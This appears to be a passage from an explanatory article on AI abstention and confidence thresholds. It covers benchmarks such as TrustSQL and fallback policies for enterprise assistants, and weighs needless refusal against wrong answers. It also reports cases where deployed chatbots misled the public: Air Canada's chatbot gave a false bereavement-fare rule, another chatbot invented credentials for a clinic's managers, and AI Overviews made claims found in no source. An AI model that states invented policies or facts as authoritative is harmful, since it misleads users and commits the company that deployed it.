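A system can give each answer a confidence score and return only the answers that meet a threshold. As the threshold is lowered, the system can answer more questions. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk (the share of returned answers that are wrong) against coverage (the share of questions answered). The area under the curve is a common overall measure, and lower is better.

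In this invented example, an assistant receives 100 questions. It is 95 percent likely to be right on each of 50 questions, 80 percent on each of another 30, and 40 percent on each of the remaining 20. The last three columns give the total value of its replies, with a = 0.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 3 | Value at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
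| Only the 95% group | 50% | 5.0% | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| The 95% and 80% groups | 80% | 10.6% | 63 | 46 | −5 |
| All | 100% | 20.5% | 59 | 18 | −105 |

The best policy answers the top two groups at c = 1 and c = 3, and only the top group at c = 9, which matches the thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. The rule applies to each question separately, so an assistant can exceed the threshold on average and still give answers it should have withheld. At c = 3, an assistant that answers everything is right 79.5 percent of the time, above the 75 percent threshold, but it would do much better by withholding the last 20 answers.

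A single score cannot show which of two systems abstains better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe one model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. By the values above, it is better if c is below about 8.4. But the second model might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions where its confidence was highest, so a fair comparison needs the same coverage for both.

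A model trained to abstain sits at one point on this plot, while changing a confidence threshold outside the model moves it along the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining one such model, TruthRL, with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. They instead trained a model only for accuracy and applied a confidence threshold afterwards. On factual questions, this model's selective risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other trained methods'. It beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the more important advantage is that a company can change the threshold without retraining.

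Developers may eventually be able to train models that adjust their tolerance for risk to the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty gives a model one fixed tolerance for risk. It describes a method for training a model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states. An earlier method had failed to do this.

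### The rule needs calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, though they usually are not.

Language models can be poorly calibrated. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74 and 97 percent, but their error rates ranged from 3 percent on a data-extraction task to 80 percent on a set of factual questions. They were most overconfident on the datasets where they made the most errors.

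Suppose an assistant reports 85 percent confidence in answers that are right only 40 percent of the time. At c = 3, the threshold is 75 percent, so it gives all of these answers. Each is worth 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

An overconfident score can still be useful if it ranks the answers well. If answers with a confidence score of 97 percent are right 90 percent of the time, a company that wants 90 percent accuracy can have the assistant answer only when its score is at least 97 percent. The company needs past questions with known answers to find that threshold. If right and wrong answers get the same scores, no threshold will separate them.

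Abstaining has a limited benefit even for a perfectly designed learner. Jiang studied systems that learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain, in yes-or-no tasks without contradictory examples. In the worst case, the option to abstain reduces the expected loss by at most a factor of (1 + c)/2 when c is above 1, or a factor of five when c is 9. In some kinds of task, given enough examples, the reduction is only a small constant factor however high c is.

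### One threshold does not suit every question type

The penalty for an error can differ from one question to another. An underwriter who wants a rough idea of last quarter's flood losses can tolerate an error that would be serious in a report to the regulator. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that allows for this by letting the rejection cost vary with the input. The insurer could, for example, set a threshold of 50 percent for exploratory questions and 95 percent for anything that goes into a filing.

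Calibration can also differ between types of question. Suppose the assistant reports 85 percent confidence on questions about claims and about brokers, but is right on 95 percent of the claims questions and 60 percent of the broker questions. At c = 3, it should answer the claims questions and abstain on the broker questions, but a single threshold on reported confidence can't separate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) studied the same problem in pattern recognition. It showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

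To set separate thresholds, the company needs enough past questions of each type. Its software also has to identify the type of each new question correctly. If it files a question about brokers under "claims", it applies the wrong threshold.

### TrustSQL and the value of refusing everything

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) was early in applying penalties to database questions. Its benchmark covers flight information, university courses, hospital records and a mixed collection of databases. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, either because the database lacks the information or because they need something SQL cannot do. One such question was about the average attendance capacity of all the shows, but the database recorded only attendance. A model averaged the attendance instead, and the query returned 1326.4 without an error.

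The reliability score is the average of these points over all questions:

| | The system writes a right query | The system writes a wrong query | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | Not possible | −c | 1 |

An abstention is therefore worth 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is u, the probability that the question is unanswerable, so the decision rule applies with a = u. At c = 3, a 30 percent chance that the question is unanswerable raises the threshold from 75 to 82.5 percent.

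Lee and colleagues used penalties of 0, 10 and N, the number of test questions. At a penalty of N, one error cancels correct answers to all the other questions. The flight database has 952 test questions, and three policies scored as follows, in percent. The difference between the scores gives the number of wrong queries.

| Policy | Wrong queries | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
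| Refuse everything | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o screening the questions | 87 | 88.9 | −2.5 | About −8,600 |
| The same, with GPT-4o also checking the finished queries | 3 | 54.5 | 51.4 | −245.5 |

The extra check removed almost all the errors, but it also cut the share of answerable questions that got a correct query from 79 to 9 percent. The lighter screening scores best when c is below about 3.9, and the extra check scores best from there to about 14. Above that, refusing everything scores best because the three remaining errors outweigh all the correct queries.

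A high penalty made refusing every question hard to beat on the other databases too. Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four datasets, and at c = 10 only 2 of the 56 scores were above 50. One of those two came from a system that wrote a single correct query and abstained on everything else. The models are old, and current ones would do better, but any system that still makes errors will score below total refusal if the penalty is high enough.

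Lee and colleagues treat a score above zero as good enough for deployment, because the benefit is then greater than the harm. That standard is too low when refusing every question scores 50, since a system that scores 30 is then worse than having no system. The 50 depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable, so in a company where that share is a fifth, refusing everything would score 20. A correct refusal may also be worth less than a right answer, since the user still doesn't have the number they asked for.

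Penalty scoring has since spread beyond databases. Kalai and colleagues propose using it in general benchmarks, and the net score in AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of c = 1. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 would fall to about −29 at c = 9, compared with 0 for a model that never answers. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty. Some developers also use such scores in training. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Database research, including SCARE, a later benchmark by the same group, has turned to detecting errors before a query runs. Other researchers are trying to guarantee a maximum error rate.

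### Setting a threshold from past questions

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from past questions so that the error rate on new ones stays below a limit, α. It does not need the model's confidence to be calibrated. One version, conformal risk control, works like this:

1. The company collects n past questions and labels the assistant's answer to each as right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers with confidence above the threshold. Call this number w.
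3. It chooses the lowest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α, and also no more than α at every higher threshold.

With 199 past questions and a limit of 5 percent, (w + 1)/200 must be at most 0.05, so the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the new question, whose answer could also be wrong. The guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that it comes from the same mix and could equally well have appeared anywhere among them.

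With fewer than 19 past questions, (w + 1)/(n + 1) is above 5 percent even if w is 0, so no threshold qualifies and the assistant has to abstain on every question. If the company wants a separate guarantee for each question type, it needs at least 19 past questions of each type.

This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, and abstentions don't count as errors. If the assistant answers half the questions, a 5 percent limit allows up to 10 percent of its answers to be wrong. Other versions of the method limit selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, which is usually what a user cares about.

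A limit on selective risk also forces a minimum amount of abstention. If the assistant would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and μ is above α, Kotte shows that it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. An assistant that is wrong on 30 percent of questions needs to abstain on at least 22 percent to bring its selective risk down to 10 percent. That minimum assumes it withholds only wrong answers. Any real confidence score will also withhold some right ones, so the true figure will be higher. A company can use the formula before it builds anything, to see whether its target is realistic.

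### A guarantee is only as good as its labels

The labels in the first step can also be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle*, studied a text-to-SQL system that writes 50 queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. Its confidence is the share of queries in the largest group. The researchers used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold, with wrong answers limited to 10 percent of all questions.

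Most researchers label a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. Two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. For example, a query that leaves out the word "flood" gives the right total if every broker claim that quarter was a flood claim.

Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two of the models without seeing the automatic labels. The experts judged that the systems with a guaranteed error limit of 10 percent returned wrong answers to 20.0 and 17.2 percent of the questions. Comparing results on several databases instead of one did not solve the problem, because it also rejected many answers that the experts accepted. The researchers estimate that the reference query was faulty for 17.5 percent of the questions. A few hundred past answers that an analyst has checked by hand are therefore more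 useful to a company than thousands with automatic labels.

### Abstaining when the model picks tables

The RTS system in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration earlier in the process, at schema linking (the choice of tables and columns).

A small model fine-tuned from DeepSeek 7B writes the names of the tables one token at a time. The researchers call the first token that departs from the correct list a branching point. The model's own probabilities were close to 1 whether the token was right or wrong, so the researchers trained small classifiers to detect branching points from the activity in the model's internal layers.

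RTS calibrates each classifier on questions with known answers, at α = 0.1. For each piece of text, a classifier returns "branching point", "no branching point" or both, and this set contains the right label at least 90 percent of the time. RTS combines the sets from the five best classifiers by a form of majority vote. Because the classifiers' errors may coincide, the combined set is guaranteed to contain the right label only at least 80 percent of the time (1 − 2α). If it includes "branching point", RTS stops.

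On the BIRD benchmark, RTS went ahead with choosing tables for 68.13 percent of questions, and 98.89 percent of those choices were exactly right. It abstained needlessly on 12.77 percent of all questions. In a milder version, a second model could overrule the warning, which reduced needless abstentions to 2.2 percent and accuracy to 90.80 percent. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

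| Policy | Right tables | Wrong tables | Abstained | Best if c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 79.7 | 20.3 | 0 | Below 0.06 |
| Abstain unless the second model overrules | 78.9 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 0.06 to 1.6 |
| Abstain at every warning | 67.4 | 0.8 | 31.9 | 1.6 to about 90 |

In the last column, a = 0 and a wrong choice of tables counts as a wrong answer. The milder version loses fewer than one right choice in 100 and avoids about 12 wrong ones, so almost any company would prefer it to never abstaining. The strict version is better for most serious uses.

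These are good results, but they apply only to the choice of tables. Two small models that were given exactly the right tables and columns still wrote the right query for only about 66 percent of BIRD questions. A company that wants a limit on wrong answers has to calibrate on the final answers. RTS also needs access to the model's internal layers, which most commercial models do not provide.

### What happens when users ask new kinds of question

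Chen and colleagues assume that the questions in use resemble those in training, and leave changes over time out of scope. They describe a variant that gives more weight to the calibration examples most similar to the new question, but its guarantee is looser.

The guarantee weakens because it applies to the average error rate over the old mix of questions. Suppose 90 percent of the insurer's past questions were about claims, with 2 percent answered wrongly, and 10 percent were about brokers, with 30 percent answered wrongly. The overall error rate is 4.8 percent, within a 5 percent limit. Then the insurer starts selling through more brokers, and questions about brokers rise to 30 percent of the total. The error rate rises to 10.4 percent, although neither the assistant nor its threshold has changed. An entirely new subject could be worse, since the past questions don't show how often the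 assistant gets it wrong.

Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. Selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and also in 14 with a method that adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives. Switching datasets is a more abrupt change than most companies will see, and the second method did much better when the questions changed gradually. But it needs feedback on which answers were wrong, and a user who receives a plausible loss ratio often can't tell whether it is correct. New products and reorganisations are therefore good times to label some recent answers and reset the threshold.

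### Is a fallback worth it?

When a semantic layer refuses a question, the assistant can stop there or use a fallback, a less trusted way of answering. The decision rule can help choose between the two. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports a benchmark with figures for an example. Ganz and Perigaud work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer.

They took 11 questions from the insurance benchmark by Sequeda and colleagues and ran each 20 times. Eight were within the layer's scope. The other three needed longer chains of joins than the layer supports, although the data for them was in the database. The share of right answers was:

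| Questions | Semantic layer, both models | Text-to-SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text-to-SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within scope | 100% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| 3 out of scope | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| All 11 | 72.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With Sonnet, the layer with text-to-SQL as a fallback should get 91.8 percent of questions right and 8.2 percent wrong, although Ganz and Perigaud did not test this combination. The layer would correctly answer the eight questions within its scope, which are 72.7 percent of the total. Text-to-SQL would get 70 percent of the remaining 27.3 percent right, which adds 19.1 points. The values below use a = 0 and count every failure except the layer's refusals as a wrong answer.

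| Policy with Sonnet 4.6 | Right | Wrong | Refused | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 3 | Value at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL alone | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0% | 29 | −42 | −255 |
| Layer alone | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Layer with fallback | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0% | 84 | 67 | 18 |
| Layer after adding three data models | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 96 | 93 | 82 |

Text-to-SQL alone is worse than the layer alone at any penalty. The fallback adds 19.1 right answers and 8.2 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth using only if the penalty c is below about 2.3 (19.1/8.2). The decision rule gives the same result, because a 70 percent chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c) only when c is below 2.3. If a refusal is worth 0.2 because it explains what is missing, the limit falls to about 1.7.

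These figures assume that every failed SQL run returned a wrong number. Ganz and Perigaud write that a text-to-SQL failure looks like a plausible but incorrect answer, but their accuracy tables do not separate wrong numbers from queries that failed with an error. An error is closer to a refusal, because the user can see that there is no answer. If half of Sonnet's failures were errors, the fallback would be worth using up to a penalty of about 4.7.

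With GPT-5.3 Codex, by contrast, text-to-SQL got all three out-of-scope questions right in every run, which would make the fallback worth using at any penalty. But three questions are far too few to establish that, and running each one 20 times does not make them 60 different questions. A system that can handle only 37 percent of such questions would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. Codex also got just 51.2 percent of the in-scope questions right with text-to-SQL. If the fallback were no better than that on new out-of-scope questions, it would be worth using only when c is below about 1.05. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) points out that text-to-SQL cannot identify which joins are problematic. Its success on the three questions therefore does not show that it would refuse when it should.

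The benchmark also favours the fallback because every question has an answer in the database. A company's layer will refuse some questions that the database cannot answer, such as the one about broker-sold flood policies when no table links brokers to policies. If half of the refused questions were unanswerable and the fallback wrote a query for each, Sonnet would be right on 35 percent of the refused questions instead of 70. The fallback would then be worth using only if c were below about 0.5.

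Extending the layer worked better than either policy. Ganz and Perigaud had a language model write three more data models, which join some of the tables in advance, so that the layer covered all 11 questions. Accuracy with the layer rose to 98.2 percent for Sonnet and 100 percent for Codex. Text-to-SQL accuracy also rose, to 90.0 percent for Sonnet and 84.1 percent for Codex. For Sonnet, the extended layer beats the fallback at every penalty because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This is a best case, because the language model knew which questions the new data models had to support. Users will ask questions that nobody planned for, and the system will still have to refuse those or fall back.

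The semantic layer can silently return wrong data, because some substitutions pass a compiler's checks, so Ganz and Perigaud overstate its reliability when they write that it never does. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87 percent of the in-scope questions correctly through the layer. In an earlier test by Ganz, reported in *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*, adding one written description raised accuracy on several questions from zero to 100 percent.

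A rival vendor has since reported a perfect score on the same questions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system that builds its own description of the database from the table definitions and the data. It got all 220 runs right without purpose-built data models. Four of the questions depend on a link through a table missing from the definitions, and the system inferred that link from column names and data. This shows that a well-designed system can sometimes fill a structural gap correctly. But developers can easily fit a system to 11 published questions, and since all of them have answers, the score doesn't measure what the system does when a link cannot be recovered.

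dbt Labs recommends the semantic layer for board reports and audits, and text-to-SQL as a fallback for exploration. This fits the decision rule, since c is high in the first case and low in the second. Its published instructions for AI agents, dbt Labs' *Answering Natural Language Questions with dbt*, are less careful. They tell the agent to try the layer, then SQL, then other methods, and to "always exhaust options before saying 'cannot answer.'" An analyst who reads the SQL before using the number may be happy with that. An underwriter who sees only "40 percent" and is about to renew a policy would be better served by a refusal, unless the fallback has proved reliable on far more than three questions.

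## Should the model ever answer from its own knowledge?

A text-to-SQL fallback bypasses the approved definitions, but it still computes its answer from the company's data. A model that answers from its own knowledge uses nothing the company has approved. There are reasonable arguments for allowing this anyway, at least for some questions.

### The case for it

Every enterprise source is incomplete. An underwriting manual, for example, may not explain what reinsurance is because its writers assumed that underwriters know. If a new employee asks the assistant about it, replying "The manual does not cover this" doesn't help them understand the term, although almost any current model could define it correctly.

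A strict rule against answering without a source discards right answers along with wrong ones. In *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026), GPT-5.5 had no source and correctly answered 74 percent of questions that combine several public facts. Joren and colleagues found that models also get many questions right when the supplied passages are insufficient.

A company also can't ban general knowledge completely, because a model needs it to understand the manual. For instance, the model has to know that water from a burst river bank is a flood. The disagreement is therefore only about what the model may assert in its answers.

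Some people also argue that employees who get a refusal will take the question to a public chatbot, which doesn't have the manual and which the company can't monitor. This is a plausible conjecture, but it is a weak reason to answer when the public chatbot would do badly too. An insurer gains little by having its own assistant make up its renewal rule just because an underwriter might otherwise ask a public chatbot.

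### Generate-on-Graph

*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) made an early, explicit case for letting a model fill gaps. It used knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as "Apple – headquarters – Cupertino". In its method, the model acts as an agent that searches the graph, and it can also supply missing links from its own knowledge.

One of their examples is the question of which time zone Apple's headquarters is in, when the graph has no time zone for Cupertino:

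1. The model works out that it needs the location of the headquarters, searches the links around Apple and finds Cupertino.
2. It searches the links around Cupertino. They show that the city is in California and borders Palo Alto, but give no time zone.
3. Software selects the most relevant links found so far. From these and its own knowledge, the model proposes the missing link, "Cupertino – time zone – Pacific Standard Time". It repeats this several times to reduce errors.
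4. The model checks its proposals, keeps the likeliest and answers the question.

To test this, they took 1,000 questions from each of two public datasets, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and the simpler WebQSP. They then randomly deleted some of the links that led to each answer. With GPT-4, the shares of right answers were:

| Dataset and method | Complete graph | 40% of key links deleted | No graph |
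|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, Generate-on-Graph | 75.2% | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| CWQ, search only | 71.0% | 56.1% | – |
| WebQSP, Generate-on-Graph | 84.4% | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| WebQSP, search only | 80.3% | 71.8% | – |

The "search only" rows are for Think-on-Graph, an earlier method that explores the graph without generating links. Generate-on-Graph beat it on both the depleted and the complete graphs, so part of its advantage must come from better searching. When Xu and colleagues switched off only the generating step, accuracy on the depleted CWQ graph fell just two points, from 50.6 to 48.6 percent. With GPT-3.5 and 80 percent of the key links deleted, Generate-on-Graph scored 34.4 percent on CWQ, lower than the 38.8 percent the same model scored without a graph.

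The questions favour a model's memory because facts about Apple's headquarters are all over the web, unlike the link between a broker and a particular flood policy. Researchers have since tried to remove this advantage. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026), for example, describes a way to build benchmarks from documents chosen by subject and date, to distinguish retrieval from recall of memorised facts.

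### Were the generated links any good?

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, reran Generate-on-Graph with a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 300 questions from each dataset at each level of deletion. They compared the links the model added with the deleted ones. With 40 percent of the key links deleted, the model added 507 links on CWQ, of which 2.6 percent exactly matched a deleted link, and 370 on WebQSP, of which 13.5 percent did. Exact matching is a strict test, because a true link that wasn't deleted counts as a miss.

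They then traced how the method had reached its correct answers on CWQ:

- 66.1 percent of the answers were reachable through real links that were still in the graph.
- 30.5 percent were not reachable through any link, so the model had supplied the answer directly.
- 3.4 percent depended on a generated link that no passage supported.

The paper's own method, TGComplete, looks for a passage that supports each proposed link and otherwise leaves the link out. It scored 38.3 percent on CWQ and 68.3 percent on WebQSP, compared with 39.3 and 64.0 percent for Generate-on-Graph. Neither difference is statistically significant, though with 300 questions a real gap of several points could go unnoticed. Leaving out unsupported links therefore seems to do little harm to the scores. The model's memory still directly supplied nearly a third of the correct CWQ answers.

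The study also found a problem with having a model generate facts and then checking them against text. Between 76 and 96 percent of the correct links had no supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles, so a strict check against that collection would reject most of the true links along with the false ones. A company that needs an audit trail may accept this, because it would not want to rely on even a true link that it cannot trace.

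El Khatib and Difallah fill gaps in the graph using patterns from the rest of it instead of the model's memory. Their software counts which relationships each type of thing usually has (people have spouses, universities have chancellors) and ranks the most likely candidates for the missing end of a link. The language model then chooses among them. With GPT-4 and 40 percent of the key links deleted, this method answered 64.7 percent of CWQ questions correctly, compared with the 60.4 percent that Xu and colleagues had reported.

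With GPT-5.5, it scored 75.9 percent on the same depleted graph, only 1.9 points more than GPT-5.5 with no graph. El Khatib and Difallah write that answering without the graph scores "well below" their method. This is a fair description of the GPT-4 results, but with GPT-3.5 the difference was also under two points on both datasets. For questions about public facts, a depleted graph may add little to what a strong model learned in training.

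Patterns cannot replace missing facts about a company's private records. If one broker sells most of the flood policies in a region, software may predict that the same broker sold the next one. That may be likely, but the answer is still improvised, and a loss ratio calculated from such predictions would not be the real figure.

### The case against it

The reader can't tell which parts of the answer came from the source, because a sentence from the manual and a sentence from the model's memory look the same, and a citation after the first may seem to cover both. Even people who try to check may fail. Kang and colleagues had two people examine 120 answers without knowing which method had produced them, and over 93 percent of the answers were not verifiable.

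General knowledge is also weakest on a company's own rules. A model has probably read a great deal about how insurers decide on renewals, so it can describe the typical rule. But an underwriter consults the manual to learn what their own insurer has decided, and the typical rule is not evidence of that. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) makes the related point that an invented policy looks real to customers when it comes through a company's own support channel.

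### Who answers for a wrong answer?

So far, courts have held the company responsible. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

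The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. That finding required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

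Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, which the chatbot's reply linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The Air Canada decision does not establish that a language model invented a policy, though articles on AI often cite it as an example of that. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may have given a badly written stock reply. The airline's material also covered the question, since the rule was on its website. The case is therefore weak evidence about how language models come to make false statements, though it is good evidence about who is liable for them.

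Two German courts reached similar conclusions in May 2026. The first case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the company's website chatbot told users its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that a chatbot's answers count as the company's own conduct, according to *A chatbot gone astray*, by the law firm Härting. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) adds that the court, like the Canadian tribunal, rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

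The consumer association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. The court ordered the company to stop making the false statements and to pay the association €260 plus interest. It allowed a further appeal, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026.

The second case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable because the summaries were Google's own content, not just search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that one of the court's reasons was that the summaries contained claims found in no source. Such claims are improvisation in the sense used here. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews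 are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the court rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes this ruling as an interim injunction based on an unusual theory of liability, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. The claimants were the companies described in the summaries, not users who had relied on the summaries.

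All three cases involve statements to the public. If the assistant invents a rule for a customer, the insurer is unlikely, given these decisions, to succeed in blaming the software. An underwriter who renews a bad policy on the assistant's advice is unlikely to sue, but the insurer still bears the loss.

### Training a model to remember less

Developers could train a model to know less instead of telling it to ignore what it knows. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace each named person, place, company or other thing in the training text with a placeholder, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents. A model trained on this text can learn how sentences about birthplaces work, but has little chance to learn where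 Obama was born.

When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied passages in the same way. The model answers with a placeholder, and the software puts the real name back.

The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. For a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens (word fragments), the results were:

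| Measure | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled without a source (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score with retrieved passages, Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Score with retrieved passages, TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Score with retrieved passages, FEVER (fact-checking) | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Abstentions, Natural Questions | 11% | 19% |
| Unsupported answers with a search tool, Natural Questions | 21.5% | 13.2% |

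The method clearly suppresses recall, and the models also made better use of passages. The paper reports a 20 to 25 percent improvement with retrieved passages, which is about right for the two question-answering sets, but the gain on FEVER was only about 6 percent. The models also abstained more often, but the abstention rate alone does not show how many of the extra abstentions were needless.

The knowledgeless model's resistance to wrong passages improved less. When the researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the context, its score fell from 92.0 to 82.6, while the ordinary model's fell from 91.2 to 78.5.

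The main drawback is that such a model is nearly useless for factual questions when retrieval fails. A company also can't easily convert a model it already has. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its recall fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for a model trained that way from the start. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned every model separately for each test, so nobody yet knows whether a large general-purpose assistant would show the same benefits.

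Another problem for the insurer is that the method removes only facts about named things. It would leave a sentence such as "Insurers often decline to renew policies with a loss ratio above 60 percent" in the training text, because the sentence contains no names, and the model could still present it as the flood rule. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn facts through descriptions and other cues. Facts learned this way may well be the ones that matter most for company rules.

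### Labelled answers

A middle position is to let the model answer from its general knowledge but label the answer as such. If the underwriter asks what reinsurance is, the assistant could reply, "The manual does not define reinsurance. This is general information, not company policy. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys to cover part of its own risk."

The label is only useful if it is accurate, and a model that writes its own labels can easily put one in the wrong place. A safer design separates the two kinds of answer:

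1. The model receives the sources and an instruction to answer only from them.
2. If it abstains on part of the question, software checks whether the company permits general knowledge for that kind of question.
3. If so, the model answers that part in a separate call, without the sources.
4. Software, not the model, puts this answer in its own box under a fixed heading.

The label then depends on how the system produced the text, not on the model's account of where it came from. The model can still include general knowledge in the first answer, so the claims in that answer need to be checked against the sources.

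A label can reduce the harm of a wrong answer by prompting users to check before they act, but it does not make the answer more likely to be right. Less harm means a lower penalty c in the decision rule. If c is 9 and an abstention is worth nothing, the threshold is 90 percent. If two thirds of users check a labelled answer and avoid the harm completely, the average penalty falls to 3 and the threshold to 75 percent. If nobody notices the label, the threshold stays at 90 percent. Checking takes time, so a right answer with a label is worth somewhat less than one with a source.

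The label therefore helps only if users notice it and act on it, and Moffatt's case suggests they may not. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply were a highlighted, underlined link to the page with the correct rule, but Moffatt still relied on the reply. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one customer and a link is not a warning label. Before relying on labels, a company should show some users labelled wrong answers and count how many users act on those answers.

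A label may not protect the company in court either. The Canadian tribunal did not expect customers to double-check, and the Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google. Neither decision depended on a label that marked a particular sentence as coming from outside the company's sources, so a court might give such a label more weight, but a company should not count on that.

### Which policy suits which question?

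Whether the assistant may answer from general knowledge should depend on the kind of question rather than on one setting for the whole assistant, because the same underwriter may ask for a definition and a renewal rule within a minute. The recommendations below follow from the decision rule and the cases above, not from an experiment that compared the policies.

| Kind of question | Example | Policy when the source has a gap |
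|---|---|---|
| Public facts | "What is reinsurance?" | Give a labelled answer |
| Company rules | "May we renew our flood policies?" | Abstain and name the missing rule |
| Figures | "What was the loss ratio of our broker-sold flood policies?" | Abstain on the number |
| Regulated advice | "Must we pay this customer's flood claim?" | Abstain and refer the user to a qualified person |

The case for answering from general knowledge is strongest for public facts that are widely known and rarely change, and it weakens quickly for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 scores 74 percent on CWQ, and at that accuracy answering is worthwhile only if c is below about 2.8. Facts that change, such as a tax rate, need a dated source because the model may have learned an old value.

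Strict refusal is clearly better for questions about company rules. The model is unlikely to state the rule correctly, and a wrong answer can commit the company to something it never decided. Even a labelled account of what other insurers do is risky. An underwriter who finds no flood limit in the company's rules may adopt a "typical" limit of 60 percent and later remember it as the insurer's own.

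A model's training data usually does not contain the **figures** needed, such as last quarter's claims. General knowledge can help to explain a calculation, but the model should not use it to choose the formula, because only the insurer can decide which definition of the loss ratio it uses.

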